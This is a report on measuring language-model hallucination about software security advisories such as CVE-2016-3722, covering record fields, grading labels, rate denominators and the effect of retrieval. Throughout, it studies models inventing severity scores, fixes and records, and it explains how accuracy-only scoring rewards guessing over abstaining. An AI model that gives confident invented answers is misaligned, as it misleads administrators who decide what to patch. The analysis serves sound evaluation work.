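# Hallucination in Language Model Answers about Software Security Advisories: Measurement and the Effect of Retrieval

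## What a security advisory records and how a language model answers questions about it

A security advisory is a published notice about a flaw in software. It lists the affected products and usually gives the remedy, most often a newer version. Publicly known flaws generally have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID of the form CVE-year-number, which vendors, customers and scanning tools can all use to refer to the same flaw. Free public databases hold the records under these IDs.

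Some administrators who find an unfamiliar CVE ID in a scan report instead ask a language model which product the vulnerability affects, how severe it is and which version fixes it. The answer will usually be fluent and specific, but it may be invented. In this report, a hallucination is a specific statement in an answer that the official record contradicts or does not support. Measuring how often models hallucinate about advisories, and how much it helps to give them the record, requires some knowledge of what the record contains and where a model's answer comes from.

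### One record, field by field

Jenkins is an open-source program that software teams use to build and test code automatically. In a notice of 11 May, Jenkins (2016) disclosed seven flaws, one of which concerned logging in. Every user could freely edit a "full name", and Jenkins checked full names before user names when it identified who was trying to log in. A malicious user with several accounts could exploit that order to stop other people from logging in.

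This flaw is CVE-2016-3722. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, print its record as a sample of the material on which they tested ChatGPT in 2024. They took it from the GitHub Security Advisory database (GHSA), which covers open-source packages. A fuller copy is CIRCL's *ghsa-3857-xm38-jmq2* (2022), kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response center. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, has its own entry for the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2016-3722*. Side by side, the three accounts look like this:

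| Field | GHSA, as copied by CIRCL | NVD | Maintainers' notice, Jenkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Incorrect Authorization in Jenkins Core | None | Malicious users with multiple user accounts can prevent other users from logging in |
| Product | Maven package org.jenkins-ci.main:jenkins-core | Jenkins; Red Hat OpenShift 3.1 and 3.2 | Jenkins |
| Severity | Moderate | 4.3 out of 10 (medium) | Low |
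| Weakness type | CWE-863 | CWE-264 | None |
| Published | 14 May 2022 | 17 May 2016 | 11 May 2016 |
| Fixed in | 2.3 (structured field); 2.3 and LTS 1.651.2 (text) | 2.3 and LTS 1.651.2 | 2.3 and LTS 1.651.2 |

Almost none of the rows match all the way across, though nobody has made a mistake. Each field is worth examining because a person might ask a model about it.

GHSA and NVD identify the affected product differently. GHSA uses its name in Maven, a registry of Java packages. NVD uses CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), a structured name for a vendor, product and version. In cpe:2.3:a:jenkins:jenkins:2.2, the "a" marks an application, and the vendor, product and version follow. NVD also lists OpenShift, a Red Hat product that the GHSA record leaves out. An answer that names only Jenkins is therefore complete according to GHSA but incomplete according to NVD.

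Severity is the field with the most detailed rules. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst rates a flaw on several scales. The string of ratings is called the vector, and a formula converts it into a score from 0 to 10. The version 3 vector for the Jenkins flaw has eight ratings. The first five, AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U, mean that the attack works over the network, is simple, requires an ordinary account but no help from a victim, and affects only the one system. The last three, C:N/I:N/A:L, mean that the attack causes no loss of confidentiality or integrity and a limited loss of availability. Each rating has a fixed weight. The first four give an exploitability term of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84, and the limited loss of availability gives an impact term of 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41. Their sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 4.3. If the final rating were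 H, for a high loss of availability, the score would be 6.5.

The score also depends on the version of the scoring system. INCIBE's *CVE-2016-3722* (2016), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the record, lists 4.0 under version 2 and 4.3 under version 3. Mend.io's *CVE-2016-3722* (2016), the security vendor's page, lists 5.3 under version 4. The question "How severe is CVE-2016-3722?" therefore has at least four defensible answers, counting the maintainers' "low", unless it specifies a version and a source.

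CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalog of general weakness types, such as SQL injection. GHSA maps the Jenkins flaw to CWE-863, incorrect authorization. NIST chose CWE-264. *Permissions, Privileges, and Access Controls*, by the security vendor Checkmarx, explains that CWE-264 is a category of weaknesses rather than a single weakness. The two codes are compatible, but a grader who compares only the code strings will see a mismatch.

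GHSA added the flaw six years after NVD did, so a model that gives the publication date as "May 2016" is right according to NVD and wrong according to GHSA. Jenkins also has a separate line of long-term support (LTS) releases with its own numbering, but GHSA's structured field has only "fixed: 2.3". Since 1.651.2 is lower than 2.3, a program that reads only that field will flag a patched LTS installation as vulnerable. The free text beside the field has the correct version limits.

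### Who assigns the ID and who writes the record

The identifiers come from the CVE Program, which the nonprofit MITRE launched in 1999 with federal sponsorship. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the program. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*, it has recruited more than 460 CVE Numbering Authorities, which are organizations authorized to issue IDs. The authority that issues an ID normally also writes the basic record, which contains a description, the affected products and some references. Red Hat issued the ID for the 2016 Jenkins flaw, as OpenCVE's *CVE-2016-3722* (2016) shows. By 2022 the Jenkins project was issuing IDs for its own flaws, and GCVE's *CVE-2022-45383* (2022) lists it as the assigner.

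NVD then republishes the record and adds to it. According to the NVD entry's change log, NIST added the CVSS vectors, the CWE code and the CPE names on 18 May 2016, a day after the record arrived. On 10 June Red Hat edited the description, changing "CloudBees Jenkins" at the start to "Jenkins". Five days later NIST changed the vendor in the CPE names from cloudbees to jenkins. The right answer to "who is the vendor?" changed within a month, so anyone who grades answers needs a dated source entry. NVD now displays a banner on the page stating that it is not prioritizing the record for enrichment. Newer records with this status may lack NIST's additions altogether. An official entry can also be false.

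GHSA ties each flaw to a package name in a registry, so that automated tools can check for that name in the list of packages a project uses. GitHub's staff review some of the records, and they marked the Jenkins one as reviewed in November 2022.

Some IDs have no usable record. A numbering authority can reserve an ID before it publishes any details. Red Hat, for example, reserved CVE-2016-3722 on 30 March 2016, but the public had no details until the Jenkins notice six weeks later. Abdullah and colleagues point to a Reddit discussion in which people asked ChatGPT about reserved IDs. The only sound answer to such a question is that no information is available. The CVE Program can also reject an ID, for example because two IDs cover the same flaw or because the reported behavior was not a vulnerability. A rejected ID stays on the list with a rejection notice, and its number is not reused.

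### Answering from memory

A language model writes its answer one token (a short fragment of text) at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Unless someone supplies a record, the model can answer a question about CVE-2016-3722 only from what it retained from training, because it has no table in which to look up the identifier. In *When ChatGPT Meets Vulnerability Management*, McClanahan, Elder and colleagues tested three OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2023, along with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They write that such models "are not factual databases", though they may do well on topics that come up often in their training data.

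Most CVE records do not come up often, and they are also easy to confuse. The seven flaws in the Jenkins notice have the IDs CVE-2016-3721 to CVE-2016-3727. Only the last digit differs, and it does not indicate that CVE-2016-3722 concerns login names or that CVE-2016-3726 concerns redirects. All seven flaws affect the same versions and have the same fix, so a model that confuses them can describe the wrong flaw and still give the right version number.

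The descriptions are not much more distinctive than the numbers. GitLab's *CVE-2023-27899* (2023) and GitLab's *CVE-2023-27903* (2023) have the same date, package and title. Both concern a temporary file that Jenkins creates with default permissions. Uploading a plugin triggers the first flaw, and uploading a file parameter through the command line triggers the second. Only the first description includes the risk that an attacker might run arbitrary code. GitHub's *Incorrect Authorization in Jenkins Core* (2023) has exactly the same title as CVE-2016-3722. Its severity is high, and it lists three patched versions, all unrelated to the 2016 flaw. Models very likely sometimes give the details of one such record for another, an error known as misattribution.

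It is harder to tell how often a given record appeared in a model's training data. Many news stories, blog posts and conference talks discuss a notorious flaw such as Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228). CVE-2016-3722 appears mainly in databases that copy one another, and nearly all of them describe it with the same sentence. The repetition may help a model retain that sentence, but the copies have differing scores and weakness codes, and outsiders can rarely check which copies were in a model's training data.

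A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. When McClanahan and colleagues asked GPT-4, released in March 2023, about CVSS scores, it answered every question by saying that its data ended in September 2021 and referring them to NVD. If a flaw was disclosed after the cutoff, a model without access to its record can rely only on the form of the question.

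New records now accumulate quickly in that gap. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 CVE disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, more than double. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts for the year up to mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck had 100,222, and the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664, about twice the 48,150 it had for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, attributes some of the longer-run growth to the fact that more organizations can now issue IDs. A model whose training data ended in December 2025 was trained on none of the roughly 100,000 records published since.

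The identifiers have grown longer as well. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw became CVE-2026-124251. (The final number can exceed the count of published records because authorities reserve IDs that they publish later or never.) A test or search tool that expects at most five digits after the year will shorten this ID to CVE-2026-12425, which is correctly formed but refers to something else, if it refers to anything.

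### Answering from a retrieved record

The alternative is to fetch the record when the question comes in and tell the model to answer from it. This is called retrieval grounding or, more commonly, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The basic pipeline has four steps.

1. Index. An operator downloads records from NVD, GHSA or another database, cuts the long ones into passages and stores them in searchable form. The store can be an ordinary index of words and identifiers. It can also hold an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that a separate model computes in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
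2. Search. For "Which version of Jenkins fixes CVE-2016-3722?", an index of identifiers can find the exact string. A search by embedding computes a list of numbers for the question and picks the passages whose lists lie nearest. That works well for "the Jenkins bug where users lock each other out". It works less well for a bare ID, because closely related records can lie almost equally near.
3. Insert. The program pastes the best few passages into the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to use only the supplied text and to admit it when the text contains no answer.
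4. Generate. The model writes its answer, now with the words "Jenkins before 2.3 and LTS before 1.651.2" in front of it.

A chatbot with web search, such as the Bing chatbot of 2023, works the same way but uses a search engine's index instead of a private one.

Retrieval lets the model use records published after its training cutoff, as soon as the index includes them. The model also doesn't have to rely on memory to tell CVE-2016-3722 and CVE-2016-3726 apart. But what it learned in training can still affect an answer that should rest only on the retrieved passage. And if the search returns CVE-2016-3726 for a question about CVE-2016-3722, the model will describe the wrong flaw even if it reads the text correctly.

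A wrong answer can lead someone deciding what to patch to waste work or leave a flaw open. An inflated severity pulls staff onto a flaw that could have waited. Most flaws can wait, since Markovic reports that Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. Understating the severity is worse. A directive from CISA (2026) requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and lets them defer the others. According to a summary by FedRAMP (2026), the federal program for vetting cloud services, the ranking depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it does. Cornelißen notes that the deadline is three days in the worst case. That is not too strict, because attackers were using one 2026 flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days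 of its disclosure. A chatbot that sends an administrator to the wrong product can use up all of that time. McClanahan and colleagues describe a case in which ChatGPT placed CVE-2016-1717 in the Linux kernel and gave instructions for protecting Linux, although the flaw is in Apple's operating systems. An operator who followed the advice would have secured the wrong machines and believed the job was done.

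## Deciding what counts as a hallucination, and which rate to report

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether the grader compares it with the model's training data or with the current record. For about four weeks in 2016, NVD listed CloudBees as the vendor for CVE-2016-3722, but it now lists Jenkins. A model that answers that the flaw is in a CloudBees product might have been trained on a copy from those weeks, in which case the answer matches its training data but not the current entry.

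### Factual errors and unfaithful answers

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests built mainly at Meta, treats factuality and hallucination as separate problems. It defines factuality as correctness according to an established outside source, and hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to in training or in the prompt. Under these definitions, the CloudBees answer is a factual error but not a hallucination if it matches the training data. The paper separates the two partly because their remedies differ. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding the knowledge that retrieval would.

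They then divide hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text in the prompt or is not supported by it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data and can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the prompt.

The intrinsic type suits answers that a model gives when it has a retrieved record, because the record is short and a grader can check each statement against it. But this check cannot detect a failed search, because an answer that accurately repeats the wrong record contains no intrinsic hallucination. In an experiment with 500 CVEs, *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) gave models the record of a different vulnerability and found that they often mistook it for the right one.

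The extrinsic type is much harder to apply to advisories, because it requires knowledge of the training data. Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models were trained on. That assumption isn't safe for an obscure CVE record. Even if it were, copies of the record differ, so a model that rates the Jenkins flaw "low", "moderate", 4.0 or 5.3 could be consistent with something in its training data. For a flaw disclosed after the knowledge cutoff, there is no training text to check.

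The remaining option is to compare answers with a dated source entry, although Bang and colleagues would class many of the errors this reveals as factuality errors. They object to factuality as a standard mainly because people may disagree about which outside source is authoritative. This is less of a problem with advisories, since a grader can name the database, field and date in advance. An administrator also has little reason to care whether a wrong version number came from bad training data or had no source at all.

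Broader definitions are common. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes factual errors, logical contradictions and fabrications with no reliable basis. That is reasonable for a survey, but a grader would need a different test for each type. For example, a grader can see without checking the record that an answer contradicts itself if it rates one flaw "low severity, 9.8 out of 10".

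### Labels for answers about a record

Marking answers only as right or wrong hides differences that matter for advisories. Inventing a fix is worse than admitting ignorance, and describing a neighboring flaw calls for a different correction than getting a number wrong. The nine labels below separate these cases. The examples concern CVE-2016-3722 unless the table gives another ID.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
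|---|---|---|
| Correct | The statement agrees with the source entry | "Jenkins 2.3 and LTS 1.651.2 fix it" |
| Contradicted | The source entry has a different value | "Jenkins 2.1 fixes it" |
| Unsupported | The source entry has nothing on the point | "Ransomware groups have used it" |
| Misattributed | The detail belongs to another identifiable vulnerability | "It sends users to another website" (CVE-2016-3726) |
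| Invented record | The ID has no published record, but the answer describes a flaw | A product and severity for CVE-2016-13580 |
| Malformed | The value is impossible in that field | A CVSS score of 43 |
| Omission | The answer leaves out something that the question asked for and the entry contains | "2.3" alone, in reply to a request for all fixed versions |
| Generic advice | The advice would suit almost any flaw | "Keep your software up to date" |
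| Abstention | The model declines or reports that it has no information | "I have no details of this CVE" |

Contradicted, unsupported, misattributed, invented and malformed statements all count as hallucinations. Omissions and generic advice are a different kind of fault, because they give the reader too little information without asserting anything specific and false.

Graders need rules to apply several of the labels consistently, and misattribution is the hardest to apply consistently. With more than 300,000 records, almost any false statement about one flaw is true of another. Thousands of records share a CVSS score of 6.5, for example. The misattribution label should therefore require either a distinctive match, such as the redirect in CVE-2016-3726, or proof that the program retrieved the other record. Without either, "contradicted" is the safer label.

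To count a record as invented, a grader needs evidence that there was no record to find. Abdullah and colleagues generated fake IDs at random, such as CVE-2016-13580, and kept only those missing from NVD. A reserved ID can also be missing from NVD, so a grader can establish only that no public record existed on a given date.

Abstention is the right response to a fake ID and a sensible one when the model has no record and little memory of the flaw, but it is a failure when the answer is in the prompt. Bang and colleagues count a refusal when the model cites lack of knowledge, lack of access or uncertainty. A model may instead refuse because the question mentions an attack, and that refusal doesn't show whether it knows the record. If the model expresses doubt but still gives a score, the score should be graded like any other, since a hurried reader will use it.

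To see the labels at work, imagine a question that asks for five fields of NVD's entry on CVE-2016-3722: the affected products, the effect of an attack, the CVSS version 3 score, the vector and the fixed versions. A model replies:

> CVE-2016-3722 is a flaw in Jenkins that lets an attacker send users to a malicious website. It has a CVSS version 3 score of 6.5 and the vector AV:N/AC:L/A:High. Jenkins 2.3 fixes it. Ransomware groups have used it. Keep your software up to date.

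| Part of the answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in Jenkins | Correct, with an omission | NVD also lists Red Hat OpenShift 3.1 and 3.2 |
| Sends users to a malicious website | Misattributed | CVE-2016-3726 concerns redirects; this flaw blocks logins |
| Score of 6.5 | Contradicted | NVD has 4.3 |
| AV:N/AC:L/A:High | Malformed | It has three of the eight ratings, and "High" is not a valid code |
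| Jenkins 2.3 fixes it | Correct, with an omission | LTS 1.651.2 is missing |
| Ransomware groups have used it | Unsupported | The entry has nothing about this |
| Keep your software up to date | Generic advice | It would suit any flaw |

This answer's hallucination rate depends on the unit counted. The rate is 67% for specific statements, since four of the six are hallucinations. It is 60% for requested fields, since three of the five contain a hallucination, but this count leaves out the ransomware claim, which belongs to none of the fields. It is 100% if the unit is the whole answer.

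Researchers have used all of these units. *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* (2025) grades each key aspect, such as root cause or impact, and counts it as hallucinated if any part is fabricated, on the grounds that a single false element can mislead an engineer fixing the flaw. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat a long response with one falsehood as an error, though they add that degrees of hallucination would be natural there. When statements are the unit, a model can lower its rate by padding an answer with easy truths. For questions about records, the field is usually the best unit. A separate count of answers with at least one hallucination will catch claims like the one about ransomware.

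### What earlier studies counted

Published error rates for advisories are based on quite different decisions about these cases. Abdullah and colleagues labeled an answer "Reliable" if it was consistent and someone might believe it was a real advisory. Their example of an unreliable answer is one whose publication year differs from the year in the CVE ID. The genuine GHSA record for CVE-2016-3722 would fail that test because GHSA published it in 2022.

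The "Reliable" label measures plausibility, which is a poor guide to truth. The evaluator rated 96% of ChatGPT's answers about real IDs "Reliable" but, in a second grading, rated 95% of its descriptions "Totally Different" from the originals. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. People who sort incoming vulnerability reports used to treat clear writing as a sign of careful work, but the spread of language models has made that sign less reliable. A plausibility rating is still useful for estimating how many false answers a reader would accept, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

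The second grading used a five-step scale from "Totally Different" to "Similar", based on both shared words and shared meaning. This scale is suited to measuring how well a model reproduces a description, but it is poor at catching wrong version numbers. An answer that copies the Jenkins description but changes "2.3" to "2.2" is nearly identical to the original, yet it leaves the reader with a vulnerable server.

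McClanahan and colleagues graded fields separately, which is closer to what an administrator needs. A CVSS score was "Correct" if it matched NVD exactly, "Incorrect" if it was wrong but had the right form (a number from 0.0 to 10.0 with one decimal place), and "Impossible" otherwise. A program can automatically reject an impossible value, such as the "queensize" that one model gave as the vector of CVE-2016-1720, but it cannot tell from the form alone that a score of 7.5 is wrong.

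However, they also put GPT-4's refusals under "Impossible", so an honest refusal received the same mark as nonsense. The grading of their mitigation questions had a similar problem. The graders first checked whether an answer concerned the right vulnerability, which is a sound rule, but the 16 answers from Bing's chatbot that failed this check were all statements that it had found nothing. Counting these as misattributions would wrongly suggest that the chatbot confused vulnerabilities when it had abstained.

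Their product categories handle partial answers better because they separate a list that is correct but incomplete from one that mixes correct and incorrect products. In the constructed answer above, listing "Jenkins" without OpenShift would be correct but incomplete. Their mitigation categories also distinguish vague advice from specific but wrong advice.

*ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves web pages about a vulnerability and then checks its own answers. The paper borrows its labels from classification and gives each answer one of them. A true positive is an accurate answer, a false positive is a hallucination, and a false negative is an omission or failed retrieval. This helps show whether a system tends to add material or lose it, but a single answer can do both. The Jenkins answer above has four hallucinations and two omissions, so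 either label would hide the other fault.

The scheme also handles vague answers poorly. For CVE-2024-0338, a buffer overflow in the web server package XAMPP, a model wrote that attackers could exploit a flaw in the system and perhaps gain unauthorized access. ProveRAG marked this as a hallucination because it didn't mention the overflow or XAMPP. But the answer makes almost no specific claims and no false ones, so "omission" is a more accurate label, and omissions call for a different remedy.

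### True statements that the record does not contain

A definition of hallucination has to specify whether a true statement counts as an error when the source entry lacks it. For example, an answer that lists OpenShift 3.1 as affected by CVE-2016-3722 is supported by NVD's entry but not by the GHSA record.

Advice raises the same problem more often. Asked about CVE-2024-0244, a flaw in Canon devices, ProveRAG recommended installing new firmware and keeping the device on a private network behind a firewall. Most of the supporting text came from Canon's pages, which NVD links to. A grader who accepted only the text on NVD's page would have to mark much of this sound advice as unsupported. ProveRAG also recommended using programming languages that prevent buffer overflows. The CWE catalog supports this advice, and the system counted it toward an accurate answer, but a printer's owner can't act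 on it.

The decision depends on what the measurement is for. If an operator has told a model to answer only from the supplied record, a true addition still breaches the instruction. It also shows that the model is drawing on memory, and the next addition may be false. Every unsupported statement should therefore count. If the purpose is to estimate harm to administrators, penalizing a correct warning about OpenShift makes little sense. The grader should check the statement against a second source chosen beforehand, such as the vendor's notice, and count it as an error only if that source contradicts it or doesn't mention it either.

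A grader can serve both purposes by marking such statements "unsupported, true elsewhere" and computing the rate with and without them. Bang and colleagues count unverifiable answers as hallucinations because their questions all have answers in the reference text. The same rule works for a question about a severity score or fixed version that the source entry contains. It is too harsh for an open question such as "What should I do about this flaw?", because most records contain only part of the answer.

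### One set of answers, three rates

Even when every answer has a label, the hallucination rate depends on the denominator. For example, given 100 questions, each about one field of a published record, a model might answer 60 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstain on 15.

- As a share of all questions, the hallucination rate is 25/100 = 25%. This is the chance that asking a question produces a false answer.
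- As a share of attempts, it is 25/(60 + 25) = 29.4%. This is the chance that an answer is false, given that the model offered one.
- As a share of questions not answered correctly, it is 25/(25 + 15) = 62.5%. This measures how often the model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

Bang and colleagues use attempts as the denominator for short answers. So does *KGHaluBench* (2026) in its first check, which tests whether a response describes the right entity. The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models, as the following table shows. The first row is the constructed example. The next two come from the Wikipedia questions in HalluLens, and the last two from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of general knowledge. Rates missing from the papers were calculated from the published ones, counting every answer in AA-Omniscience as right, wrong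 or an abstention.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 60% | 25% | 29% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 9% | 8% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 53% | 43% | 45% | 91% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

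Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o hallucinate about equally often when they attempt an answer. GPT-4o is far worse on the other two rates because it almost never declined, while Llama declined 83% of the time. But Llama answered only one question in eleven correctly, so its low rates would be of little use to someone who needed an answer. Among the 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were similarly almost equally reliable when they answered, but differed by 55 points in the last column.

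The last column gives the share of questions not answered correctly that ended in a false answer. Any model that never abstains scores 100% there, even if it gets 99 questions right and one wrong. This makes the rate misleading for comparing results with and without retrieval. Suppose a model answering 100 questions from memory gets 20 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 40. With the record supplied, it gets 90 right and 8 wrong and abstains on 2. False answers fall from 40 to 8, and the rate among attempts falls from 67% to 8%, but the rate in the last column rises from 50% to 80%.

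The hallucination rate over all questions is therefore the natural main figure for judging retrieval, with the rate over attempted questions beside it to show how far a user can trust an answer. Both should be accompanied by the raw counts of correct, wrong and abstaining answers, which also help readers spot the common mistake of excluding refusals from grading but keeping them in the denominator. ProveRAG's test of Llama-3.1-8B did this with 40 refusals, so its 331 accurate answers about exploitation appear as 69% of 482 instead of 75% of the 442 that the system graded.

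Questions about nonexistent IDs need their own rate. The right response to them is to abstain, so if they were mixed with questions about real IDs, an abstention could be either a correct response or a failure to answer. Bang and colleagues call this rate the false acceptance rate, meaning the share of nonexistent things that a model treats as real. For GPT-4o it was 19% on made-up names of businesses, events and products, but 66% on names of species and medicines assembled from parts of real ones. A fake CVE ID is more like the second group, because it has exactly the form of a real one.

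### What the AA-Omniscience figures measure

The hallucination rates readers are most likely to see in late 2026 use the least familiar denominator. In AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, divides wrong answers by all answers that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The company measured a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The lowest rates in the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, include 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

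These figures differ from the share of answers that are false, which can be estimated using the net score the company also publishes. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, and it was 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, and that Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Opus therefore knew more of the answers, but it also guessed more. Among the questions each model attempted, about 21% of Opus's answers and 7% of Carbon's were false.

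The figures also do not concern security advisories. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes the original test as 6,000 questions on business, the humanities and social sciences, science and mathematics, health, law and software engineering. One question asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. Leading models differ greatly in how readily they guess, even though the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. This is a good reason to record abstentions in a test of CVE questions, but the results cannot predict the error rate on such a test.

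Rates are also harder to compare over time when the test questions change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not by itself mean that the newer model guesses more.

OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower than 51%. Fortune (2026) checked archived copies of the launch announcement and found that OpenAI had changed the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% the same day. Both 2% and 51% were called a "hallucination rate", but readers can't tell much from either about how often a user will get a false answer unless they know the questions, the conditions and the formula.

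### Why ignoring abstentions rewards guessing

Many tests report only accuracy, which avoids the choice of denominator. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps hallucination persist.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's candidate answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such grading. They also examine ten widely used tests and find that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance and one gives partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on these tests may therefore be training them to guess when they don't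 know the answer.

Suppose the model guesses on the 15 questions in the constructed set where it had abstained, and gets 3 right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, but false answers also rise, from 25 to 37. McClanahan and colleagues came across a real case when they used a special prompt to get GPT-4 to answer instead of refusing. It produced CVSS scores that it described as fictional, and 7 of 540 were correct. In a ranking by accuracy, these answers would place above GPT-4's ordinary refusals, which scored zero.

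*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another incentive, training from human ratings, in which people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. The proof about scoring establishes what a test taker should do to maximize its score. How much of any particular model's hallucination comes from test scores remains an empirical question. The proof still settles how a careful evaluator should grade, because accuracy is a flawed measure whatever caused the model's behavior. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the same reason for subtracting wrong answers in its net score.

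Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question how confident the model should be before it answers. With a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The formula gives a penalty of 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9, although their paper prints 2 for 0.75.

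In the constructed set, with a penalty of 1, the cautious model scores 60 − 25 = 35 and the guessing model scores 63 − 37 = 26, so the cautious model now ranks higher, as it should. With a penalty of 9, the scores are −165 and −270, and both models would have done better to abstain on every question. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm across all uses of a model, but it is more practical for a single use. An administrator who gets an abstention can open the NVD page in a minute, whereas one who gets a false fixed version may leave a server exposed for months. This is a reason to set a high threshold for questions about fixes, and perhaps a lower one for questions about a weakness code.

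Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy-only grading still rewards a model with a search tool for guessing when the search finds nothing useful. A comparison of answers with and without the advisory record should therefore use the same penalty for wrong answers and the same permission to abstain in both conditions. If only the prompt with the record tells the model to admit when it has no answer, any fall in false answers may come from that instruction rather than the record.

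## Choosing the vulnerabilities, the questions and the sample size

The choice of vulnerabilities can change a hallucination rate as much as the choice of denominator. Suppose a model gives false answers to 10% of questions about famous flaws and 60% of questions about obscure ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 35%. If 90% of users' questions concern famous flaws, users get false answers 15% of the time. If a program asks about randomly chosen records, 1% of which describe famous flaws, the rate is 59.5%. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose questions the test should represent before selecting records.

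### Drawing the records

The evaluator starts with the full list of published vulnerability records, groups them by year, severity, prominence and whether they were published before or after the model's training cutoff, then samples at random from each group.

A calendar rule is simpler but less safe. McClanahan and colleagues took the first 15 CVEs published in each month from January 2016 to December 2018, 540 in all. Anyone can reproduce that sample. They chose a period that began just after CVSS version 3 came into use and ended before the earliest training cutoff among the models. But 15 records usually cover a day or less, and vendors publish in batches. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, so few of them appear in the first days.

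The severity of the sampled vulnerabilities matters because a model can get questions right by repeating a stock answer. GPT-3.5 gave a CVSS score of 7.5 for 72% of McClanahan and colleagues' questions. If many of the sampled vulnerabilities had a true score of 7.5, the model would appear to know their scores. Sampling from all the severity bands reduces this problem. The evaluator should also report how many questions a program would get right by always giving the most common score.

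A vulnerability's fame is harder to define, but the number of references in its NVD entry is a workable substitute. Without a selection rule, researchers tend to choose well-known flaws for convenience. *OmniVul*, a 2026 Linux kernel benchmark by Kandalam, Duong and colleagues, kept only CVEs with enough material to answer its questions, and gave priority to those with exploit code, patches and developer discussions. It also tested GPT-4o on 50 less-documented CVEs. The model's average score over 23 attributes was 3.21 out of 5 on these, against 3.15 on 200 well-documented ones. This doesn't show that fame is unimportant, because the prompts included web search results, and fame should matter more when a model answers from memory.

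The same record can fall before one model's training cutoff and after another's. Records should be sorted by the date the flaw first became public. GHSA dates CVE-2016-3722 to May 2022, so sorting by GHSA's date would place it after the cutoff of a model trained on data up to 2021, even though that model could easily have seen it. It is best to leave out records from the few months around the cutoff, because developers give only approximate cutoffs.

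A comparison across the cutoff also needs questions that depend on memory. In *CTIBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) gave five models the descriptions of 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024, after the models' cutoffs, and asked for the CWE codes. Four of the five did slightly worse on a comparison set from 2021. The older records were probably no easier because the question contained the description, so the models had to classify a text rather than recall a record. Among other benchmarks, HalluCVE splits its records at the cutoff, and SECURE has a set of out-of-distribution questions.

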